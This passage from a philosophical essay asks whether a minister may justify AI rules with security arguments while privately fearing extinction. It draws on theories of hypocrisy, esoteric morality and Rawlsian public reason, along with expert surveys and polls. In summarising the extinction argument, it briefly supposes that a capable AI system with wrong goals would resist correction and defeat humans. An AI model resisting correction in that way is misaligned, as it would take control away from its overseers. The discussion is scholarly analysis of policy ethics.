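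In version 4, "not my main reason" suggests that security is at least a minor reason, which is false. The minister would instead have to say, "I don't believe this argument, but some of you may." Carey's principle permits this, but Wong would still call it manipulation. Few politicians would try it, because an argument loses most of its force when a minister who has read the intelligence says it is wrong.

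## The view that insincere justifications can be acceptable

Carey lets officials use arguments they reject if they admit that they reject them. Some writers would excuse even officials who don't admit it. One defence is that insincerity in politics usually does little harm and sometimes does good, even on ordinary questions such as tax rates. Another is that officials should normally mean what they say, but very high stakes can justify concealment. The minister in version 4 of the test case could try either defence.

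### Hypocrisy as a lesser vice

The political theorist Judith Shklar thought liberals worried too much about hypocrisy. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), she ranks cruelty as the worst vice. Someone who ranks hypocrisy first may prefer an openly brutal ruler to a decent one who pretends to be better than he is. Shklar also thought liberal democracy encourages hypocrisy, because politicians have to persuade people who disagree with one another and profess ideals that no government fully lives up to. Opponents find it easier to show that a politician has broken his own principles than that the principles are wrong. When both sides do this, they argue about each other's characters and neglect the policy.

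Benjamin Franklin was one of the politicians she admired. In his autobiography, Franklin describes raising money for a subscription library in Philadelphia. People were reluctant to back a project that might raise his standing above theirs, so he presented it as the idea of a group of friends. This was slightly deceptive, but the subscribers got the library they paid for, and it was no worse for having been Franklin's idea. The minister in version 3 hides a more relevant fact, that the rule's proposer thinks the stated case for it is too weak.

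Elizabeth Markovits, another political theorist, criticised the demand for sincerity in a 2006 article, *The Trouble with Being Earnest*, and in a later book on Plato and frank speech. She thinks plain speaking is itself a rhetorical style, so an audience that prizes it can reward whoever performs it best. In *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, Chrisman (2022) notes that she finds a similar obsession with sincerity in ancient Greek politics. He also points to recent politicians who succeeded by seeming unafraid to offend and treat their own crude remarks as proof of authenticity.

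That is a good reason not to judge politicians by how sincere they seem. It matters less for the standards officials should set for themselves, because they don't have to infer their own beliefs from outward signs such as tone of voice.

In *The Case for Insincerity*, Kang (2003) defends religious people who offer secular arguments for a law without sincerely accepting them. Greenawalt had called this "deceitful", Audi "manipulative" and Rawls "hypocritical". Kang divides such complaints into those about consequences, such as alienation and civil strife, and those about fairness, because equal respect entitles people to a rational justification for laws that coerce them. He accepts both concerns, but argues that sincerity is "at best irrelevant and at worse harmful" in meeting them. He offers no hard empirical evidence for this and argues instead from how politics works, since people's worldviews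 are sometimes incompatible and open discussion often can't settle their differences.

Suppose a Baptist wants to restrict gambling because it is sinful, but talks to an atheist neighbour only about debt. They may well get on better than if they had argued about sin, and the atheist has still heard a reason that an atheist can assess. But this argument fits the minister's case poorly. The Baptist avoids a quarrel that would probably go nowhere, since people have argued about God for centuries without settling the matter. A forecast about AI depends partly on evidence, so people can make some progress by discussing it, and the minister's silence may prevent that.

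### How public argument constrains hypocrites

The social theorist Jon Elster made the best-known argument that hypocrisy can be useful. Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, a French translation of a chapter from 1995, imagines an assembly whose members are rational and care only about their own interests or their group's. He admits that this is unrealistic. He wants to know why such people would bother to argue from principle when they could bargain or simply vote, and he finds several reasons:

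- Members with no stake in a question may listen to an impartial argument, so each side has a reason to offer them one.
- Speakers who seem to be acting on principle also seem unlikely to back down, and their opponents may give way first.
- If a law is a deal between private interests, public-spirited language makes it more expensive for everyone else to find that out.
- Other people may punish speakers who openly appeal to their own interests.
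- The losing side can accept defeat with less humiliation if it loses to a principle.

All of these depend on some people being sincerely impartial, or at least on others believing that some are. Nobody would gain by faking concern for the common good if everyone knew that no one had it. Elster thinks a few impartial people might be enough to make many others imitate them, though he calls this pure speculation.

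Elster then explains how arguing insincerely changes what people propose. Suppose the rich want a tax cut for all the rich and nobody else. They could say that everyone will benefit in the end, but this argument suits them so well that listeners will be suspicious. They may do better to propose a cut for some of the rich and some poorer people. Their motives are no better, but the need for a believable argument has made them give something up. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", and he thinks it makes decisions fairer, on average, than bargaining does.

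Pretending may also change people's motives. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, sets out a simplified version of Jürgen Habermas's theory of public debate, in which nobody can praise the common good forever without starting to care about it. Like Pascal's unbeliever who goes through the motions of faith, "one will end up having the preferences that initially one was faking". Elster calls this a psychological premise and warns against explaining it by people's wish to make their beliefs match their words, since preferences formed that way aren't really their own. The warning would apply to a minister who came to believe the security argument by repeating it.

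Some of Elster's own examples suggest that the civilizing force of hypocrisy can be weak. In the 1920s, Yale's administrators wanted fewer Jewish students but didn't want to announce a quota after a scandal at Harvard, so they adopted a policy of geographical diversity. This worked against applicants from the New York area, where many Jewish families lived. The policy could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee, so the administrators gave up something by disguising their aim, but it still served their purpose. At various times in American history, officials used literacy tests for voters in a similar way, to keep black people or Catholics out of politics. Neblo's example of Alabama also suggests that the force can be weak, since more people lost the vote there once legislators had learned to give acceptable reasons. How much hypocrisy helps seems to depend on how far people have to depart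 from their original aims to give an acceptable argument.

Unlike all these people, the minister has a hidden reason that is not selfish, but the need for a publicly acceptable argument still limits what the minister can do. If the public will accept only security arguments, the minister must settle for a rule that those arguments can justify, one that requires permits for release and export but perhaps doesn't cover what developers do in-house. This is a good result if the fear of extinction is mistaken, because developers avoid an unjustified burden, but if the fear is correct, the rule may lack its most important part.

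The security reason also consists largely of factual claims, which Elster treats separately from appeals to principle. He describes a union leader who, instead of threatening a strike, warns that the members are so angry that nobody will be able to stop them from walking out. The employers may suspect that the leader could stop them, but can't be sure, because the leader may know things they don't. A minister who cites secret intelligence is in a similar position, because few people can check claims about a hostile state's plans, whereas anyone can see that a tax cut for the rich suits the rich. Public argument therefore does least to restrain the minister in version 4 when the evidence is secret.

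### Tests of Elster's claim

Elster, in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, compares two assemblies that wrote constitutions. The Federal Convention met behind closed doors in Philadelphia in 1787, while the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791 debated in front of spectators. James Madison's notes from Philadelphia record both exceptionally good discussion and exceptionally hard bargaining. Southern delegates, for example, threatened to leave the Union and made little effort to argue that slavery was right. The French deputies always spoke in terms of the public interest, as the theory would predict.

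But publicity also made some of the French deputies less sincere. Radicals insisted on roll-call votes, and lists of members who had opposed radical measures circulated in Paris, so some deputies spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster concludes that an assembly should do some of its work in private committees and some in public, and he thinks Spain may have come close to the right balance when it wrote its 1978 constitution. The comparison between the two assemblies is suggestive, but they differed in so many ways that it can't isolate the effect of publicity.

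Naurin's *Deliberation behind closed doors* was the first comprehensive test of the theory that publicity makes people argue in a more public-spirited way. If the theory is right, lobbyists should argue more selfishly when they expect privacy. Naurin chose business lobbyists because they are presumably the political actors most used to thinking in market terms. He interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm, using scenarios, and compared the results with a sample of previously confidential lobbying letters. He found that the theory seems to overrate the effect of publicity, but also that lobbyists have to adapt to the norms of the forum even behind closed doors.

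This counts against the idea that an audience civilises people, but less against Elster's broader idea that selfish people have to find impartial arguments. A civil servant who receives a private letter may still have to defend the eventual decision to others, and so has little use for a letter that says only that a policy would make a company richer.

Jürg Steiner and colleagues scored the quality of argument in several national legislatures for their 2004 book *Deliberative Politics in Action*. They found that politicians tended to justify their positions more fully in public sessions but to treat their opponents with more respect in private ones.

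Both studies measure how people argue, but Elster's main claim is that hypocrisy makes decisions fairer. A lobbyist can write a public-spirited letter without giving up anything the company wants, so to test this claim we would need to know whether the proposals changed as well as the language.

### Standing by what one says

Chrisman thinks the usual complaint that politicians are insincere confuses two different faults. Speakers lack what he calls expressive sincerity if they don't believe what they say. They lack discursive integrity if they don't take responsibility for it, which in political debate means giving reasons when others disagree and revising the claim if the objections are good. Someone who answers every challenge with "it's just my opinion" may be sincere but lacks discursive integrity. Chrisman also knows philosophers who will defend a claim endlessly while leaving him unsure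 whether they believe it.

Chrisman gives three arguments for paying more attention to discursive integrity, one of which concerns majority rule. According to many democratic theorists, people who lose a vote have reason to accept the result only if there was a genuine exchange of reasons beforehand. Chrisman considers an official who justifies the use of force with reasons she doesn't believe but knows will convince the people affected. He says this is annoying and may be morally wrong, but that those people can still examine her reasons and reach a good decision. If she also refuses to respond to objections, it is hard to see how the discussion could continue.

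He also argues that people often don't know what they think about complicated questions, and that sometimes there may be no fact of the matter. Many people say that eating meat causes extreme cruelty to animals and go on eating it. It isn't obvious whether they believe what they say, or what a duty of sincerity would therefore require of them, but they can still try to answer objections. Finally, he argues that we shouldn't take anyone's word on controversial political questions, because we can usually find someone else who says the opposite. We need to hear people's reasons, and knowing that they are sincere isn't enough.

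Chrisman does not defend insincerity, and he thinks norms against it are important. But his distinction shows that some insincere ministers are better for public debate than some sincere ones. A minister in version 3 who publishes the evidence about hostile states, answers questions and withdraws claims that turn out to be wrong contributes much more to debate than a minister in version 1 who dismisses every critic as naive about terrorism.

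Chrisman's advice not to take people's word is harder to follow when the evidence is secret. The minister in version 3 could also concede every point about hostile states and still keep the rule for the unstated reason. Chrisman mentions a related worry from the philosopher Mark Lance that a politician might be good at justifying and retracting claims but not act on them because he doesn't believe them. Such a minister might win the debate about terrorists and then spend most of the enforcement budget on the risk of losing control of AI.

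Chrisman has some sympathy for Carey's honesty principle and calls it a middle ground. He doesn't think it goes far enough, since officials could be honest about their reasons without being willing to defend them.

### Secrecy for the greater good

The classic source of the argument from high stakes is Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness. He noticed that an action might do good only if it stays secret, perhaps because other people would copy it in situations where it does harm. A utilitarian should then accept that it can be right to do something, or to recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to recommend it in public. Sidgwick added that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about this conclusion too. Philosophers call the view esoteric morality. Bernard Williams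 ridiculed it as "Government House utilitarianism", comparing its followers to colonial governors who thought they knew what was good for the people they ruled.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 article, *Secrecy in Consequentialism*. They agree that openness is usually better, but they don't think secrecy alone can make an action wrong if the action has the best consequences, including every bad effect of keeping it secret. A defender of this view can also explain why most of us dislike it by arguing that people who are suspicious of secret exceptions to moral rules will generally behave better than people who aren't, so the suspicion is useful even if some of the exceptions are justified.

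The minister could make the case for an insincere justification look quite strong. Suppose Parliament votes next week, the evidence for the danger is good, and three undecided members think talk of extinction is absurd but would support the rule on security grounds. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where a friend was hiding, and it would seem strange to permit that lie but forbid a misleading speech that might save millions of people.

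Schwartzman leaves some room for this thought, since he lets judges depart from sincerity in extraordinary circumstances. Legal scholars often discuss a judge before the American Civil War who believes slavery is a terrible wrong and can free a fugitive only by pretending that the law requires it. This judge can see the injustice clearly, has the victim in court and may have no honest way to help. The minister's position is different in most respects, because other people dispute the forecast, the minister is free to argue for it, and the debate over the rule may last for years. Human extinction would be extraordinary, but an exception that covered everything a minister said about AI would not be narrow. The exception would better fit a sudden emergency with no time to persuade anyone.

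### Whether officials could announce the deception in advance

In his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. For example, a government that intends to break its treaties whenever this is convenient can't say so, because nobody would sign a treaty with it. Kant accepted that a principle could be announced publicly and still be unjust, since a ruler with overwhelming power may have no need to hide an unjust plan.

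The philosopher Sissela Bok developed a more practical test in *Lying* (1978). She argues that anyone considering a lie should first look for a truthful alternative and, if there isn't one, ask whether reasonable people, including those to be deceived, would accept the justification. Bok wants this outside check because liars tend to exaggerate the good their lies will do and overlook the damage to trust. In a democracy, she thinks, governments may use only those kinds of deception that citizens could debate and approve beforehand. Unmarked police cars meet this standard, since people can approve of the practice without knowing which cars are unmarked. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign fails it because he presented himself as the candidate of peace while his administration was planning to widen the war in Vietnam, and voters could hardly have agreed in advance to be deceived about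 the choice they were making.

The results of both tests depend on how we describe what the minister is doing. Consider two principles:

- Ministers may defend a law with whichever sufficient reason most people share.
- Ministers may pretend to find a reason sufficient when their real reason would lose votes.

A government could announce the principle about shared reasons without much trouble, and most voters probably assume that politicians already follow it. Announcing the principle about pretending would defeat its purpose, because people would stop trusting what ministers said about security. The principle about shared reasons applies only to reasons a minister thinks sufficient, so it does not cover the minister in version 3, who may be tempted to appeal to it. Chrisman suggests that politicians and citizens should openly debate the rules of political debate, and this would be one way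 to find out which principles people would approve.

Someone who accepts esoteric morality can reply that these tests beg the question. Sidgwick argued that some actions are right only if nobody announces them, so of course they fail a test of publicity. This reply is reasonable against Kant but less effective against Bok, because utilitarians also have to worry about bias. Officials who hide their reasoning are more likely to get the consequences wrong, and utilitarians have to take those mistakes into account.

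### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The minister in version 3 thinks the security reason is too weak on its own. The rule has a 40% chance of passing if the minister gives both reasons and a 45% chance if she or he gives only the security reason. The rule does 100 units of good if the extinction reason is sound and 40 units of harm if it isn't, because its costs to developers then outweigh its benefits to security.

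A minister who is certain of being right will think concealment gains 5% of 100, or 5 units. The table adds three complications, each on top of the last.

| Assumption | Both reasons | Security only | Gain from concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister is certainly right | 40.0 | 45.0 | +5.0 |
| The minister has a 30% chance of being wrong | 23.2 | 26.1 | +2.9 |
| If the minister is wrong, disclosure gives critics a 50% chance of stopping the rule | 25.6 | 26.1 | +0.5 |
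| Another official, with a 50% chance of being wrong, copies the minister's choice | 41.6 | 39.6 | −2.0 |

Critics can correct a forecast only if they have heard it. If the minister is wrong, giving both reasons lowers the chance of passing a harmful rule from 40% to 20%, while concealing the forecast leaves it at 45%. The last row covers a second law with the same stakes and chances of passing. The official in that case is less reliable than the minister, and so loses 2.5 units by concealing the forecast.

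For one official, the gain from concealment is:

*pdB* − (1 − *p*)(*d* + *as*)*H*

Here *p* is the chance that the official is right, *B* is the good the rule does in that case, and *H* is the harm it does otherwise. The chance of passing with full disclosure is *a*, concealment adds *d*, and *s* is the chance that critics stop a mistaken rule. The minister's numbers give 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5. Each of the following changes would be enough to reverse that result on its own:

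- The chance that the minister is wrong rises from 30% to more than a third.
- The critics' chance of stopping a mistaken rule rises from 50% to more than about 60%.
- Concealment adds less than about 4.1 percentage points to the chance of passing, instead of 5.
- The harm done by a mistaken rule rises from 40 units to more than about 47.
- There is more than a 20% chance that the less reliable official copies the minister.

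The example also ignores the chance of a leak. A 10% chance of losing 5 units of public trust would cancel the whole gain.

People who fear extinction will say that 100 units is far too low. If the rule would do 10,000 units of good, the minister gains about 347 units by concealing, and none of these small changes makes much difference. This is the best point in favour of the high-stakes defence, but it assumes that concealment doesn't affect what the rule does. A minister who argues only from security may end up with a rule that works less well against extinction. If the weaker rule does less than eight-ninths as much good, a 45% chance of it is worse than a 40% chance of the better one, even if the minister is certainly right and however high the stakes are. A loss of that size, about 11%, seems quite possible if the minister has to leave out the provisions on in-house use.

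Other officials can also appeal to very high stakes. One might secretly believe that slowing down AI would let a dictatorship take over the world, and so oppose the same rule with a made-up argument about jobs. If the stakes excuse the minister, it is hard to see why they don't excuse this official too.

### Verdicts on the four versions

On the view that insincerity is harmless or useful, versions 1 and 2 are easy to accept. Version 3 is also acceptable if other people can check the security argument and the minister responds properly to objections. Golding would add that the argument is as good as it would be from someone who believed it. Version 4 is acceptable on the same conditions, but they are harder to meet. If the evidence is public, listeners may lose little from the minister's disbelief. If the minister is holding back intelligence that undermines the argument, listeners can't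 correct the deception, and it may well harm them. Chrisman's standard also counts against this minister, who would have to keep defending claims while hiding the best objection to them.

There is little need for the high-stakes defence in version 1. The minister gives a reason they think sufficient, and could announce this practice without making it fail. If the extinction forecast is wrong, the minister still thinks the rule worth having, so the calculation about hidden mistakes mostly doesn't apply. Version 2 is similar unless someone asks about motives and the minister gives a misleading answer.

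The high-stakes defence might change the verdict on Version 3. Esoteric morality permits the concealment if it does more good than harm once we count mistakes, imitation and damage to the rule itself. Kant and Bok would both reject the concealment, and Schwartzman's exception doesn't seem to cover a minister who has time to argue openly. Version 4 is harder to justify, because the minister misleads people about both the threat from hostile states and the reason for the rule. Sidgwick's view could still allow this in a real emergency. But if the truth came out, people would have less reason to believe the minister's next warning, including one about extinction.

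## Whether fear of extinction from AI is a public reason

If the extinction reason is like an appeal to scripture, which reasonable people may reject, then a minister who leaves it out is only doing what Rawls asks of officials. But if it is a public reason, the minister needs some other defence for leaving it out, such as that the security reason is sufficient anyway.

Whether fear of extinction is a public reason matters most in version 3, where the minister thinks the security reason is too weak to justify the rule alone. If it is public, the minister can openly give both reasons for the rule. If it isn't, the minister may still mention it, but Rawls's proviso requires public reasons that are sufficient without it. The security reason could meet that requirement in versions 1 and 2, where the minister sincerely thinks it sufficient. In version 3, the minister would have to narrow or drop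 the rule.

The extinction reason is really an argument with several premises. Most people who accept it rely on the first three of these, and some add the last:

1. Citizens' lives matter, and the state should protect them.
2. Advanced AI might kill everyone.
3. Even a small or uncertain chance of this justifies coercive rules now.
4. Extinction would also prevent vast numbers of future people from living, which makes it far worse than the deaths of everyone alive.

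The premise about citizens' lives is easy to accept as public, since Rawls lists the general welfare among his political values. Some believers care more about eternal life than about survival, and Rawls says that a reasonable doctrine may rank salvation above political values but does not let it override them.

### Whether a disputed forecast can be a public reason

Rawls's guidelines of inquiry set out which factual claims people may use in public reason. *Political Liberalism* allows generally accepted common-sense beliefs and forms of reasoning, along with "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (quoted in Badano and Bonotti 2020, *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism’s Accessibility Requirement*). Rawls would exclude elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. These limits are meant to let citizens check the grounds on which the state coerces them.

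Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016), in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, call the part of Rawls's account about science the Scientific Standard Stricture. They accept that it is meant to play an important role, because without it public reason would give less definite answers and be less public. But they object that Rawls neither explains when science is non-controversial nor justifies giving science this special status.

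The missing definition matters because a claim can be controversial among scientists or among citizens. Few climate scientists doubt that people are warming the planet, but many citizens do. In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, Kappel (2021) defends relying on science in such cases, even when the objectors seem sincere, rational and well informed. This defence doesn't help the minister much, because experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI.

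Harry Brighouse argues that public reason should exclude controversial moral premises but not controversial factual ones, because people can revise their empirical beliefs, unlike their moral beliefs, without revising their identities. On this view the forecast about AI is admissible, but so is a president's claim that climate change is a hoax. In later work on government agencies, Kogelmann and Stich take the opposite view, that officials should return to common ground when reasonable people disagree about science, just as they should when people disagree about values. That would exclude the forecast, along with much of what agencies now rely on.

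The accessibility requirement falls between these two, since it requires only that others be able to assess a reason by common standards. Badano and Bonotti argue that this test accommodates scientific reasons much better than shareability does. The usual case for the extinction forecast seems to pass it. Its proponents argue that developers can't reliably control what goals an AI system acquires, that a capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction, and that humans might lose the resulting contest. Critics can say which step they reject and point to tests of existing systems. A minister's dread of machines would not pass on its own, because others would have no way to assess it.

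The political theorist Andrew Reid has asked when a scientific claim should count as "fixed", meaning beyond reasonable disagreement. *Public Reason Liberalism and the Certification of Scientific Claims* (Tyndal 2019) takes up this question. The extinction forecast is clearly not fixed, but officials often offer forecasts that aren't, such as those about inflation or the next pandemic. They go wrong if they present such a forecast as settled or treat everyone who doubts it as unreasonable. An official who says that AI will kill everyone would break Rawls's guidelines, since no accepted science supports that claim, but could much more easily defend saying that it might and explaining why.

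### What experts think

The best-known expert figure comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which asked AI researchers for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that the survey used four versions of the question, and that the median was 5% for three and 10% for the other. Because the question also covered disempowerment, the median does not mean that the typical researcher saw a 5% chance of everyone dying.

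A University College London survey seems to point the other way. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses collected in summer 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. They also criticise surveys that ask researchers for probabilities, because these treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide their uncertainty and disagreement.

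The two results are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The London survey had a response rate of only 7.6%, so the people who replied may not be typical.

Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

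Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* regard such numbers as guesses rather than careful risk analysis. Their criticism is reasonable, since nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions and people who build AI systems aren't necessarily good at forecasting disasters. The surveys are weak evidence of how likely extinction is, but better evidence that many informed people take it seriously and many others don't. A minister could cite that disagreement as a fact without breaking Rawls's guidelines.

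### Whether a small chance justifies a rule now

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and consider only a country of 340 million people, about the size of the United States:

0.01 × 340,000,000 = 3,400,000 expected deaths

This figure excludes foreigners and everyone not yet born. Spread over the rest of the century, it averages about 46,000 deaths a year, more than the roughly 40,000 people who die on American roads annually. Few people think driving licences and speed limits need an unusual moral theory to justify them.

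To assess the rule, though, we need to know how much of the risk it removes. If *N* is the population, *p* the risk of extinction and *r* the share of that risk the rule removes, the expected number of lives saved is *N* × *p* × *r*. A rule that removed a hundredth of a 1% risk would save 34,000 lives in expectation. American agencies value each death prevented at roughly $10 million in their cost-benefit analyses, so saving those lives would be worth $340 billion.

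The arithmetic shows that someone can favour strict rules for the sake of people now alive, without any view about the distant future, but it doesn't show that the rule is justified. If the chance of extinction is one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the same rule saves only 34 lives in expectation and is worth $340 million, which may be less than it costs. And *r* could be negative if permits push development into countries that take less care.

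People also disagree about whether to multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die. An expected 3.4 million deaths here means a 99% chance that nobody dies this way and a 1% chance that everyone does. Some people think a state shouldn't impose definite costs on developers to prevent a danger nobody has observed. Others think it should be more cautious than the expected number of deaths alone would justify, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

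These are mostly disagreements about how to weigh considerations that everyone can see are relevant, and public reason allows such disagreements. Governments already set safety standards for nuclear plants and track asteroids to guard against unlikely disasters, so precaution in general is not a sectarian idea. The theory that one must always maximise expected value, however tiny the probability, is much more disputed, but the minister doesn't need it if the chance of extinction is anywhere near 1%.

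The liberal conceptions that Rawls has in mind give basic liberties special priority over claims of the general good. If publishing a model is protected expression, a large number of expected lives saved does not automatically justify restricting it. The minister can reply that the liberties of everyone alive are also at stake, but must still explain why a less restrictive rule would not be enough.

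### Future people and longtermism

Some people who fear extinction care most about the future generations it would prevent. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many longtermists think humanity could last for a very long time, and that its extinction would therefore be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone but allowed a recovery.

If we count enough future people, even a tiny chance of extinction could justify almost any restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is one in a billion and that 10 trillion more people would live if humanity survived. Among the 340 million citizens now alive, the expected loss is about a third of a death, worth perhaps $3.4 million to prevent. Including the future people raises the expected loss to 10,000 lives.

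Rawls describes society as cooperation "over generations" and includes the blessings of liberty for "our posterity" among his political values. A minister can therefore offer a public reason for avoiding ruinous debts or for leaving a habitable country to the people who will live in it. Extinction differs because it would leave no posterity. To count the trillions of people who would never be born as a loss, one has to think that it is bad, other things equal, if happy people never come into existence. Some philosophers accept this, while others think we should make people happy if they exist or will exist, but have no moral reason to create happy people.

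That dispute seems to result from the burdens of judgment, and it would be hard to settle using ideas that citizens of a democracy already share. Longtermists usually argue from secular premises, but Rawls doesn't count a moral doctrine as a public reason just because it is secular. The strong claim about future people therefore seems to belong to a comprehensive doctrine, or at least to a part of one that reasonable people may reject.

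Most citizens hope that their families, their country and the projects they care about will continue after they die. This hope is easier to share than a claim that depends on calculating the value of trillions of lives, so an official could probably use it as a public reason. It is also a weaker claim, and would not justify extreme measures against a one-in-a-billion risk.

A minister who holds the longtermist view can therefore ask whether the rule would still be justified if only living people counted. If so, longtermism adds the kind of support that Rawls expects citizens to find in their own doctrines. But if the minister thinks the chance is one in a billion, the case for the rule depends almost entirely on future people. A speech about protecting the lives of the audience would then have the same fault as the security speech in version 3, because the stated reason would be real but,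 in the speaker's own view, too weak to justify the rule.

Longtermism can also affect the forecast itself. In *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, Badano starts from a growing consensus among philosophers of science that scientists can't eliminate value judgements from their work. They have to decide, for example, how much evidence is enough to issue a warning. He argues that scientific advisers to policymakers therefore have a duty to follow public reason. An adviser who accepts weaker evidence for a warning about AI because trillions of future lives are at stake would break this duty, even if the report mentions only evidence about AI.

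### What the public thinks, and why popularity is not enough

YouGov (2025) found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race than in March of that year. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

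That wording is easy to agree with, because "could potentially" covers remote possibilities and people may be concerned about an outcome because it would be terrible, not because they expect it. Fewer people agree when asked whether extinction is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so the minister's security reason is closer to what most people fear.

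None of these figures shows that the extinction reason is public. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, public reason is not a way of identifying principles that people already consent to. If 73% of citizens feared that God would punish the nation with a plague, a minister still could not use that fear to justify a law to the other 27%, because the majority's agreement would not give them a reason they could reasonably accept. Conversely, the right to a fair trial is a public reason even when the defendant is widely hated.

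Polls can still provide some indirect evidence. A fear that only one sect could understand would probably not spread across the political spectrum. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026. In 2023 the figures were 42% and 45%, so the growth has been among liberals. Even if fear of AI became identified with one party, the argument for it would be just as accessible, though fewer people might be willing to listen to it.

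The polls also make it harder for a minister in 2026 to excuse silence about the fear of extinction by saying that the public has never heard of this reason or would find it unintelligible. The minister might still expect to lose the votes of particular legislators by raising it, but that is a tactical concern that doesn't affect whether the reason is a public one.

### The same questions about the security reason

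The security reason has a similar structure. It rests on the claims that the common defense matters, that AI could give hostile states, criminals and terrorists dangerous capabilities, and that preventing this is worth the burden on developers. It also depends on the rule working, which requires a forecast of how fast other countries will build comparable models and whether thieves will steal existing ones. Experts can reasonably disagree about all of this.

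The evidence is better for some parts than for others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts extend a record of measured losses, and no comparable record exists for extinction. But forecasts of fraud are little help in judging the risk of terrorism. When the same forecasters considered how AI might cause a disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, they most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, and less often mentioned deliberate weaponisation by people.

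If a disputed forecast can't be a public reason, the security reason fails too, and so does the justification for much of defence policy, since nobody can prove that a weapon will deter an enemy. If such forecasts are acceptable when others can assess them by common standards, the extinction reason is also public, as long as it rests on the lives of people now living and a chance of extinction large enough to matter to them. The two reasons differ mostly in strength. The security reason can draw on attacks that have already happened, while the extinction reason concerns a much larger harm that nobody has observed.

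Secrecy can make the security reason harder to assess than the fear of extinction. Rawls wants public justification to appeal to "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". Researchers have published most of their arguments about losing control of AI, so a minister could present them to Parliament, but may be unable to present the intelligence about hostile states.

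## What is known about officials' reasons in AI policy

We can stipulate what the imaginary minister in the test case believes, but we have to infer what real officials believe from their statements and the rules they have made. Three recent decisions resemble the test case. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw two models. None of the documents and interviews described below shows an official who privately feared extinction and cited security to hide that fear.

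### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be an official's own words, especially if written at the time and for colleagues. A private memo in which a minister called the security argument too weak, and said the real worry was losing control of AI, would put that minister in version 3. Interviews from years later are less reliable, because former officials like to think they foresaw events and argued well, and may exaggerate both. An official can also speak only for himself or herself, while a government rule usually needs the approval of many people, who may support it for different reasons.

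A poor fit between a rule and its stated purpose is suggestive, but honest rules often fit badly too. Officials compromise, hurry, misunderstand the technology or lack the legal power to do what they would prefer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of rules with a hidden purpose fit their stated purpose badly, and that 60% of rules without one do as well. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a hidden purpose, and then finds a poor fit, should update to:

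(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

That is a small change. A poor fit between a policy and its stated reason also doesn't show what the hidden purpose is. Protecting a domestic industry or punishing a disliked company is a more familiar motive than fear of extinction.

Officials sometimes keep supporting a rule after its stated reason has lapsed. If hostile states got models as good as the ones the rule protects, and the minister still wanted permits, something else would have to explain the minister's support. It might be habit, or a new reason that nobody had thought of when the rule passed. It might also be a second reason the minister had from the start, as in version 1, but that wouldn't show that the stated reason was insincere.

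An opponent's accusation is not evidence of an official's motive unless a document supports it. A chip company that loses sales has an incentive to allege a hidden agenda whether or not there is one. An official's silence about extinction isn't evidence of motive either, because the official may never have given it much thought.

### The chip export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, gave the official reasons for the 2022 controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to make military decisions faster and to run autonomous military systems. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its citizens. The rule covered the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the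 bureau said it would refuse most licence applications by default.

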